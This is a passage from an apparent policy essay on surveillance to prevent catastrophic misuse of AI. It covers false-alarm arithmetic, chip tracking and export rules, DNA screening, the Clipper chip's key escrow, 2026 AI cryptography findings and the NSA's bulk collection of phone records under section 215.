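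Monitoring would also have gaps. It does little about governments, which hold the deadliest weapons, and Bostrom concedes that stronger control at home may make wars between states worse. A single country that refused to join could shelter the person who ends civilisation, so he thinks some dangers would also require effective world government. It is also unclear whether mass monitoring finds the right people. Official reviewers found little evidence that the bulk collection of American telephone records after 2001 had stopped attacks, and there is also a mathematical reason for doubt.

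### A million false alarms

Suppose that one billion people use an AI service and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector reads every conversation, catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 plotters and about one million other people, so roughly one alarm in 10,000 is true. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. When the target is very rare, even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than true ones.

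A second stage of review greatly reduces the number of innocent people flagged if its errors are independent of the first stage's. If it is as accurate as the first, it passes on 98 of the 99 plotters and about 1,000 of the million innocent people that the first stage flagged.

Real reviewers are unlikely to be so independent. The first detector will tend to flag toxicologists, thriller writers and teenagers who make morbid jokes, and the next reviewer may find the same people suspicious for the same reasons. The last row of the table shows the result if the second stage still catches 99 per cent of the plotters but also flags one in ten of the innocent people it reviews.

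| Method | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 99 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Detector and independent review | 98 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 11 |
| Detector and review with similar blind spots | 98 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A large AI company could easily afford a brief human review of each of the million alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time staff for a year, and cost a little over $8 million at $50 an hour. Properly investigating all million cases, at 40 hours per case, would occupy 25,000 investigators for a year and cost $2 billion. If an independent second stage first cut the cases to about 1,100, fewer than 30 investigators would be needed. These figures assume that the detector judges each user once a year. If it made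 a fresh set of mistakes every day, even the ten-minute reviews would need about 38,000 reviewers and cost $3 billion a year.

So a rich government could pay for the system. The more serious problem is the harm to people it flags by mistake, who may have a stranger read their conversations or the police come to their door. Bostrom supposes that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The detector alone would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each plotter, far above that ratio. An independent review would reduce the ratio to about ten to one. A frightened public might then accept imprisoning everyone flagged by both the detector and the review, although about ten in eleven of those prisoners would be innocent.

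The system also misses two of the 100 plotters, one at the detector and one at the second stage. Catching 98 out of 100 would be an excellent result in ordinary policing, but the argument for the panopticon rests on a weapon so destructive that one user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Officials who took that seriously would loosen the system to catch the other two, and it would then flag many more innocent people. They would also struggle to estimate how many plotters they were missing, because real cases are too rare to test the detector on.

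### When the cure is also a catastrophe

Even a detector that worked would have to be worth the loss of freedom. Bostrom accepts that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which need not involve anyone's death. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the rise of a stable AI surveillance regime would meet that definition. If so, the fifth premise requires weighing one possible catastrophe against another, and nobody knows the probability of either.

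The danger of such a system depends largely on whether a country could get rid of it later. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and far more informers, but the regime still fell in 1989, partly because the security forces in Leipzig did not fire on the crowds. An automated system needs fewer people, so fewer can refuse an order, and it can find the organisers of a protest before a crowd gathers. The collapse of past surveillance states is therefore only weak evidence that a country could remove an automated one.

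Bostrom suggests building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He argues that a dangerous discovery might spread within hours, leaving an unprepared government no time to build the system. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. To reduce that risk, he would require several independent parties to agree before the system could operate, and would show officials only the information their tasks required. He adds that doing this carefully in calm times might prevent a government from building a worse system in a panic.

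*Enlightened Surveillance* (2013), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, goes further and argues that total surveillance could increase some freedoms. Governments and companies restrict technology for everyone because a few people would misuse it. If the authorities could stop those few individually, everyone else could have the technology. This might appeal to a biologist who has to wait months for a licence. But people would gain these freedoms only if the authorities lifted the restrictions, and the people under surveillance would have little power to make them do so.

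Bostrom's best argument is the need for preparation, but it applies equally to stockpiles of masks, better ventilation and faster vaccine production. These also take years to build, and they would be of little use to a tyrant. It would make sense to exhaust such measures first. Bostrom says it might be prudent to begin with partial solutions, including air filtration and closer tracking of laboratory materials.

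### Watching things instead of people

Dangerous projects usually need physical items, such as AI chips or laboratory-made DNA. These are easier to monitor than thoughts and conversations because there are fewer of them and they come from a limited number of suppliers. The government also learns less about people's private lives by monitoring them, at least at first.

The Chip Security Act, the American proposal closest to becoming law, concerns chip location checks. It aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China and other barred destinations. In June, Congressman Bill Huizenga (2026) offered a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be an audit at the customer's site, a declaration by a trusted company or a "ping" check, in which a trusted server sends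 the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. That may be enough to show that the chip is not in China, but it doesn't give an exact location.

Huizenga's text allows the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, and it does not cover chips inside the United States. The end-user will usually be a company, and the text does not provide for identifying the people who use the models running on that company's chips.

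The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that support for chip controls grew that month after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They also attached the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which covers chip-making equipment. Congress had yet to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

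The industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told a congressman that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia's tracking software, now called Fleet Intelligence, shows how such monitoring can widen. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. It records each chip's location, temperature, power consumption and workload. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that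 Nvidia then made enrolment a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in the region. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia required the software at all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia will use it to verify chips during US government inspections. In about a year, a voluntary maintenance tool had become part of export enforcement. It still collects information about machines, but months of workload readings could reveal a good deal about a customer's business.

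**Customer checks by cloud providers** fill a gap in location checks, because a chip can sit legally in Malaysia while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If a data centre refuses to answer, the department may presume that the supplier knew of a violation.

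These checks apply to companies that rent computing power on a large scale, not to a student using a chatbot. But the rule also covers access through intermediaries, so a supplier may need to ask about its customer's customers. If the threshold were lower, the checks would also cover small firms and individual researchers.

The department previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, and Congress has not enacted a bill the department supported to change the law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the department has the authority to impose all of the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

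**Reporting of large training runs** covers even fewer organisations. A developer tells the government when it is training a model with more than a certain amount of computation, and may also describe its security and test results. President Biden's 2023 order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations. Few companies train models on that scale, and they can report without naming any users. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Lowering it would bring in universities and eventually hobbyists. A government could also extend reporting from the training of models to their use, which would bring it much closer to the users themselves.

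**DNA synthesis screening** deals with people more directly. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous germs and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The company therefore learns the customer's name, institution and something about the research. Bostrom would have a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA as a service, rather than let anyone buy a synthesis machine.

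The base rate is more favourable for DNA orders than in the earlier example. If 100,000 people ordered DNA and one of them planned an attack, a screen with the same error rates would raise only about 100 false alarms. Staff could resolve many of them by phoning the laboratory. Screening could widen if benchtop machines that make DNA became common, because the authorities might then want each machine to log everything it made. A database of orders would also be valuable to a police force or a rival company, because it would show who was working on what.

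**International treaties** could extend the monitoring of chips and training to many countries at once. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the computing power used in training, and inspectors would verify the limit by tracking AI chips and checking how they were used. The draft has no legal force. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) still hoped that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a treaty to pause AI development.

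The draft would also ban research that brings superhuman AI closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Enforcing this ban would require monitoring people as well as hardware, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, where counting chips would not reveal it. Somebody would have to know what particular scientists were working on, and might want to read their messages or question their colleagues. Supporters could reasonably reply that AI researchers are a tiny group compared with the billions in Bostrom's thought experiment. But these researchers are also among the people best able to say whether the treaty is working, and they may say less if they know that inspectors are watching them.

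Treaties might also give governments a second use for records they first collected to catch smugglers. Huizenga's text makes the Commerce Department's record of chips and end-users optional. Rehman, who wants tougher controls, argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

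## Key escrow and government access to encrypted messages

In 1993 the United States tried to introduce the Clipper chip, a mass-market device that encrypted telephone calls and left a spare key with the government. This would have built a monitoring point into the device before anyone had committed a crime with it. The chip used a form of key escrow, in which third parties hold copies of encryption keys and release them to the state under set conditions. Key escrow is one kind of exceptional access, a built-in way for the state to read encrypted data without the user's consent. Clipper failed, but governments have returned to the idea many times since.

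### How the Clipper chip worked

Until the 1970s the NSA had a near monopoly on American cryptography. Academics and companies then began to catch up, and in 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for the general market, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Officials feared that police who tapped such a phone would record only noise. In April 1993 they offered the Clipper chip as an alternative, and AT&T put the chip in its phone.

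The chip encrypted speech with Skipjack, a classified cipher from the NSA. Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*, described the chip as tamper-proof, which was meant to stop anyone from extracting the cipher and using it without the spare key. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) sets out the parts of the system. A call and a wiretap would have worked like this:

1. The two telephones agree on a session key, an 80-bit number that they use for one call only.
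2. The chip in each phone scrambles the speech with Skipjack and the session key.
3. Each chip also encrypts the session key with its own permanent "unit key". It adds its serial number and a check value, encrypts the bundle with a "family key" common to many chips, and sends the result along with the call. This bundle is the law enforcement access field.
4. Police with a wiretap order record the call. They use the family key to open the bundle and read the serial number, but they still can't read the session key inside.
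5. They send the serial number to two escrow agents and certify that they have authority for the wiretap. Each agent holds one component of that chip's unit key and releases it.
6. A special device combines the components into the unit key, recovers the session key and decrypts the call.

The split was well designed, because a single corrupt agent could not listen to anyone. The device combines the components by comparing them bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Someone who steals one component learns nothing about the unit key, because all 2⁸⁰ possible keys (about a million billion billion) remain equally likely.

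Once police had a unit key, however, they could decrypt every call that phone had made or would make, including calls outside the period of the court order. They could also hear what the other person on the line said, since both phones used the same session key. In rules that Godwin (1994), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, circulated online, the Justice Department promised that the decryption device would no longer be able to decrypt a chip's calls once the wiretap authorisation ended. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) gave no rights to the people whose calls the police intercepted, and a defendant could not have a recording excluded from trial because officials had broken the rules.

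### A standards body with half the keys

In February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST and an office in the Treasury as the escrow agents. NIST was the civilian agency that had just adopted Clipper as a federal standard. In a press release the same day, NIST (1994) called itself a "non-regulatory agency" that promotes economic growth by working with industry, and it would now also hold one of the two components that police needed to tap any Clipper phone.

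Using NIST had some advantages, since its staff would not hear any calls and a keyholder outside the police might notice a forged or sloppy request. But the escrow agents' job was to check certificates, and they had no authority to ask whether a wiretap was justified. The arrangement was also awkward because Congress had put NIST in charge of civilian encryption standards in 1987, partly to keep that work away from the NSA. A bank that asked NIST which cipher to trust was now asking an agency that helped decrypt calls. CAISI is now part of NIST.

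### The case for Clipper

The government's case was more reasonable than its later reputation suggests. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented a voluntary programme that would improve privacy while meeting the legitimate needs of the police. Its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) warned that terrorists and drug dealers could use encryption too. Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, often spoke of kidnappings in which decrypting a call might save a child's life. The FBI later called the problem "going dark", meaning that investigators have a lawful order and a recording they can't understand.

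Officials also said that they were asking for no new power, because courts could already authorise wiretaps and Clipper would keep those orders useful. Clipper gave customers better protection against everyone except the government. Its cipher, Skipjack, used 80-bit keys, whereas the existing federal standard, DES, used 56-bit keys. A spy trying every possible key would therefore have about 17 million times as many to try against Skipjack.

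Police arranged an ordinary wiretap with the telephone company after they suspected someone. Clipper was new in requiring a spare key for every customer from the day the phone left the factory. American courts were authorising around a thousand criminal wiretaps a year, so the government would have stored keys for huge numbers of people it would never have reason to investigate.

### 320 comments and a weak market

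NIST asked for public comments before it adopted the standard. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) lists comments from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the commenters from outside government opposed the standard. The comments are a poor measure of public opinion, because 225 of them came through a campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. But seven federal organisations also complained that the government had not explained how the escrow system would work, and a member of NIST's advisory board called the proposal "content-free".

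Many of the objections concerned trust. Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals opposed the secret cipher because outsiders could not check it for flaws. NIST replied that independent experts had examined Skipjack, and that it had to stay secret or somebody would build devices with the cipher but without the escrow. This was true, but it meant that customers had to trust a cipher they could not check so that the police could have access. Some commenters added that foreigners would never buy the chip. A German company, for example, had little reason to protect its secrets with a chip whose spare keys were held in Washington.

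Others doubted that the government could keep the keys safe from its own staff. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994), a study for Congress, reports that in 1992 auditors at the Internal Revenue Service, part of the Treasury, identified 368 employees who had used a taxpayer database for non-business purposes. Some had looked up neighbours and celebrities, and some had issued fraudulent refunds. Splitting the keys between two agencies would have made such casual snooping much harder, but it would not have stopped an official with a false certificate.

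NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Even if every criminal wiretap had involved a Clipper phone, the running cost would have been about $16,000 per wiretap. In practice few would have, because a drug dealer could buy a different phone. One industry organisation and 20 individuals made this point, and NIST answered only that the government wanted to encourage widespread use. A voluntary system would catch careless criminals, but careful ones would avoid it unless the government made it compulsory or it drove out its competitors.

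Five industry organisations and 200 individuals commented that they wanted a guarantee that Clipper was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST said that the administration would not propose such a law. But in 1997 the House intelligence committee endorsed a bill that would have required new encryption products sold in the United States to allow government access, though Congress never passed the bill.

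In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the Clipper chip's law enforcement access mechanism was unreliable.

The government tried to create demand by buying the phones itself, partly with money the Justice Department had seized from criminals, but private customers stayed away. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Issue Update on Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* reports that AT&T and VLSI Technology announced a rival chip with strong encryption and no escrow in January 1995. Industry observers took this as a bad sign for Clipper, because AT&T made the Clipper phone and VLSI manufactured the chips. Escrow did better where the customer was also the keyholder. The Defense Department ordered hundreds of thousands of cards containing Skipjack for its own messages. NIST withdrew the standard as obsolete in 2015.

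### What the experts concluded

The National Research Council published its history as an appendix to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a study that Congress had requested. The study committee included former officials, cryptographers and business people. It accepted that encryption would hamper some investigations but concluded that wider use would do more good than harm, partly because encryption prevents crimes such as industrial espionage. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States. The committee thought escrow was too untested to promote aggressively, but that the government could try it on its own communications.

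The committee rejected the government's policy even though most of its members had received classified briefings. This counts against the claim, often made by officials, that critics would change their minds if they knew what the agencies know. The briefed members also reported that the public could debate the policy sensibly without seeing secret material.

By then the government had moved on to "key recovery", which allowed private companies to hold the spare keys. It offered easier export licences to firms that promised to build such systems. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Blaze, examined what it would take to provide police access under this plan in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They took no position on whether the police should have that access.

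Their answer was mostly about scale. The government wanted keys within two hours, at any time of day and without the user's knowledge. A national system would have to serve thousands of police forces and millions of users, and its staff would have to recognise a false request in the middle of the night. Each store of keys would also attract thieves, since one break-in could expose everyone whose keys were there. Modern systems can discard a session key after use, so that a later theft doesn't expose old messages, but key recovery would remove that protection. The authors thought building all this securely was beyond the experience of their field.

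Exceptional access may still be safe in some cases. Many companies keep spare keys to their employees' files in case a worker forgets a password or leaves. Keeping such access safe gets harder with more users and keyholders, and with greater demands for speed and secrecy. In 2000 the US government largely gave up on key escrow and relaxed its export rules on encryption.

### From telephone networks to private messages

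Police did get a law for the telephone network, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to design their systems so that they can carry out wiretaps. As a compromise, carriers do not have to decrypt what customers encrypt themselves, which left room for today's encrypted messaging apps. The president's budget proposals for 1996 showed more support for the wiretap law than for key escrow. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they included $100 million for the wiretap law and reportedly specified nothing for NIST's work on the escrow standard.

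CALEA is the best test so far of government access on a national scale. It has helped police in many thousands of cases. But in 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large telephone companies. The hackers copied call records and some information collected for court-ordered surveillance, from which China could have learned which of its spies the FBI was watching. That December, American officials advised people to use encrypted messages, which the FBI had complained about for three decades.

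The Salt Typhoon hackers seem to have exploited ordinary faults in network equipment, and they would have found call records even if CALEA had never existed. Critics often say the hackers got in through wiretap systems, but the public evidence does not establish this. In a clearer case in Greece in 2004 and 2005, intruders used the interception software in Vodafone's network to spy on the prime minister and about 100 other people. CALEA remains in force. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, ruled that the law requires them to secure their networks against intruders, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

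In January 2025 Britain's Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that gives only the user the keys. Apple could not obey without redesigning the product. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February and challenged the order before a tribunal, where the government failed to keep the existence of the case secret. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. British newspapers reported in October 2025 that the Home Office had issued a second order, limited to British users.

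The order has some of the same problem with foreign buyers that hurt Clipper. Apple sells much the same phone everywhere, and if it built a way in for the British government, other governments would ask to use it. Limiting the order to British users reduces the diplomatic offence, but Apple would still face the engineering problem of creating and guarding the mechanism.

The European Commission's 2022 proposal would intrude further on private life, because it covers everyone's messages, not just suspects'. It would let authorities order messaging services to look for images of child sexual abuse and attempts to groom children. An encrypted service can comply only if software on the user's phone checks each message before encrypting it. Supporters point out that technology companies send more than 20 million reports of suspected abuse a year to an American clearing house, and that many of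 these would disappear if every service encrypted its messages. That would be a serious loss, because the victims are children who can't easily report the crime themselves.

The encryption stays mathematically intact under this plan, but someone else decides what the phone looks for. *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 paper that shares several authors with the 1997 report, warned that a government could add political material to the list without users knowing. Recognising copies of known images is fairly reliable, but judging whether a new picture or conversation is criminal would run into the same base-rate problem as searching for plotters among a billion AI users. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 EU governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, which they then had to negotiate with the Parliament.

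### The NSA and the AI companies' discoveries

In these disputes, governments wanted a way around encryption they assumed was secure. In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in the encryption itself. At first the AI companies could publish these weaknesses. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use.

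*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this research. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the NSA wanted only small, defined teams to do such work, in close coordination with the agency. The NSA made the request before rumours reached the public in late November.

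On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and does not have the new weaknesses. It said that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to read later, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The NSA and two other government offices also said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but Bitcoin still fell sharply. An American official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) that people "don't need to hoard food", as they report in *The world is not ending*.

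In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses and reported them to the government. They consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027. The statement did not mention a pause. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the statement appeared to confirm that the companies were still running tests, while VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had complied.

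The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed coordination with the security agencies and said researchers should delay disclosure when defenders need time. But she opposed slowing the research itself, since nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried to break it and failed. Fortune disclosed that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is standard in her field.

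She is right that publication and research are separate questions, but the case for a pause is stronger than she allows. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work, and it can't steal results that nobody has produced. A delay of a few months could also give banks and hospitals time to replace their systems. But defenders can't repair a weakness they don't know about, and a pause in America would leave them without warning if a foreign laboratory found it first. Which consideration matters more depends on how close the foreign laboratories are, and the public has no good evidence about that.

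### An older bargain with cryptographers

The NSA had tried to restrain cryptography research before. In the late 1970s, academics published methods that let people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. An NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers gave the talk after consulting the university's lawyers. The agency also imposed a secrecy order on a professor's patent application, then lifted it. At the NSA's request, a higher-education association set up a study group, which recommended voluntary review as a compromise. From 1980, researchers could choose to send papers to the NSA for review before publication.

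By 1996 the NSA had asked for only a few changes under the arrangement, and the National Research Council found no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. In 1980 the NSA had offered to take over all government funding of unclassified cryptography, which might have done more harm because it would have exposed every research proposal to secrecy review. The White House decided that the National Science Foundation should continue to fund the field alongside the NSA.

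Like the 1980 bargain, the 2026 request was formally voluntary, but it went further. Reviewers in 1980 saw finished papers, and an author who disagreed could publish anyway. The NSA has now asked companies to stop or narrow the work that produces the results. Academics also knew about the review scheme and could debate it, whereas the request to the AI companies stayed secret for some time. The companies are also less free to refuse. They had seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's models offline in June, and VandeHei reports that the government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after NSA scrutiny, a practice he compares to a secret regulatory regime.

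Secrecy may be easier to maintain this time, because a few companies own the strongest models and can control who uses them. This is a practical advantage for the NSA but a loss for outside cryptographers. More than 20 of these cryptographers formed a group in late November to assess Anthropic's published work. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, they urged the laboratories to share what they had tried, including which systems resisted attack. The companies could probably publish many of their failed attacks while keeping the successful methods secret, because failed attacks give an adversary little help and show everyone else which ciphers deserve confidence.

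### Lessons for models and chips

Several features of Clipper recur in proposals to monitor AI. An order requiring AI companies to keep every conversation in case the police later wanted one would, like escrow, set up access to everyone's conversations so that the police could read a few. A remote off switch for AI chips would need a secret key, and anyone who stole it could shut down data centres on several continents. Governments also still favour voluntary schemes, such as CAISI's agreements with developers, that they can back with purchasing and export rules.

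The analogy is weaker for ordinary chatbots. AT&T could not understand an encrypted call, so the state needed a special mechanism to listen. An AI company can usually read its users' conversations because its computers have to process the text. Monitoring them doesn't require weakening encryption, so most of the 1997 report's technical objections don't apply. Defenders of privacy have to argue instead about who may look at the records, for what purpose and for how long. If companies begin to offer services that hide the text even from themselves, a demand for access would raise the whole Clipper problem again.

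A faulty chip location check might reveal where a company keeps its hardware, but unlike a flaw in key escrow, it would not expose anyone's messages. The checks are also harder to evade, because training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, whereas anyone with a computer in the 1990s could write encryption software.

Using a model is much easier than training one. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, and anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model without a company watching. A rule that required monitoring of commercial chatbots would then have the same weakness as a voluntary escrow chip, since careful criminals could go elsewhere while ordinary users stayed under observation. The government has a stronger case for monitoring AI than it had for monitoring telephones in one respect, because a wiretap usually helps to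 solve or interrupt an ordinary crime, while a single successful attack with a pathogen might kill millions. But someone planning such an attack, whom the government most needs to find, also has the strongest motive to avoid the monitored service.

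## Function creep: monitoring after the attacks of 11 September 2001

In late 2001, soon after the attacks of 11 September, the NSA began collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. It hoped to find future attackers before they acted, which is also the main reason given for monitoring the users of AI models. Several such programmes have run for long enough that there is now evidence of how often they catch anyone and whether governments keep to their original purpose.

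### What counts as function creep

People use "function creep" for almost any unwelcome new use of a system. The AI Now Institute gives the example of an employer who installs an entry system to control access to company grounds and later uses it to record attendance. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defined the term more strictly, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

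The "proper activity" is the job for which people accepted the system. A change is transformative if it turns the system into a different kind of system, even though each step seemed like a small extension. People who don't notice the change as it happens never get a chance to debate it. Koops thinks that calling a change "function creep" is a way of demanding that debate.

Function creep differs from an expansion that legislators openly vote for. In 2024 Congress added international drug trafficking to the subjects on which American agencies may collect foreigners' messages, as JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024) explains. Opponents could read the bill and lobby against it. Function creep also differs from abuse, which breaks the rules. A police officer who looks up a former girlfriend in a criminal database has not changed the database's purpose, and the usual remedy is to discipline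 the officer. Discipline does not help against function creep if everyone involved has followed the rules as government lawyers read them.

### How every telephone call became "relevant"

The best-documented case is section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within seven weeks of the attacks. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) traces its history. The Board is a federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and civil liberties.

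Since 1998 the FBI had been able to ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, for records from four kinds of business: carriers, hotels, storage companies and vehicle-hire firms. The FBI had to give specific facts suggesting that the person the records were about was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 removed both restrictions. The FBI could now seek "any tangible things" from anyone, provided it wanted them for an authorised investigation. In March 2006 Congress again limited these requests by requiring reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to such an investigation.

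Until 2006, the NSA based its collection on secret authorisations that the president renewed every 30 to 45 days, rather than on this law. After the *New York Times* exposed a related programme that intercepted international calls and emails, the telephone companies became uneasy about handing over records without a court order. Government lawyers looked for a statute that could authorise the collection and chose section 215. Congress was publicly debating how to restrict that section at the time, but nobody told the public about the plan. Judge Malcolm Howard of the surveillance court approved the application on 24 May 2006. His ten-page order set many conditions on how the NSA could use the records, but he issued no opinion with it to explain why the law allowed the programme.

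The word "relevant" was an obstacle, since almost none of the records had anything to do with terrorism. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because the NSA could find terrorists' calls among billions of others only by searching all of it. The Board called this circular. The same reasoning would make all hotel bookings, bank records and library loans relevant as soon as the government had software that could search them. The only fact offered to justify collecting the phone records was that terrorists use telephones, whereas courts had previously let investigators demand large files only because of some fact about the case, such as a suspicion that a particular doctor was committing fraud.

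Three of the Board's five members concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme. Elisebeth Collins Cook, one of the two dissenters, thought the government's reading was permissible and noted that at least fifteen federal judges had approved the programme. Those approvals are evidence that officials acted in good faith, but the surveillance court had heard only the government's side and did not explain its reasoning in an opinion until August 2013.

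Section 215 is an unusual example of function creep because the legal power expanded while the purpose hardly changed. The NSA wanted the records to find terrorists in 2001 and was still using them for that in 2013, and the Board saw no evidence that anyone had used them for harassment or blackmail. But a power to obtain particular records for a particular case became a power to collect nearly everyone's, and Americans could not have learned this from reading the statute.

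The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not the callers' names or what they said. The court allowed an analyst to search for a number only after one of 22 designated officials had found a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" linking it to terrorism. The analyst could then follow the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each telephone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach about a million telephones.

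The NSA did not always follow these rules. In January 2009 the Justice Department learned that the NSA was automatically checking incoming records against an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which officials had approved fewer than 2,000. The NSA had built the list under the president's programme, before the court's rules existed, and kept using it. The Board blamed such failures on the programme's size and complexity, and found no bad faith.

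The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published the first article based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

### What the telephone records achieved

The government offered twelve examples of success. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied them with access to classified material. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In five of the twelve, the records helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which can save investigators time. In most of the others, the records repeated what the FBI had found by other means.

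The best-known example is Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA discovered him because he emailed an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan whose messages it was already reading. The FBI put more than 100 agents on the case and followed him from Colorado to New York. He gave up the plan when he realised they were watching. The bulk telephone records supplied one new number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

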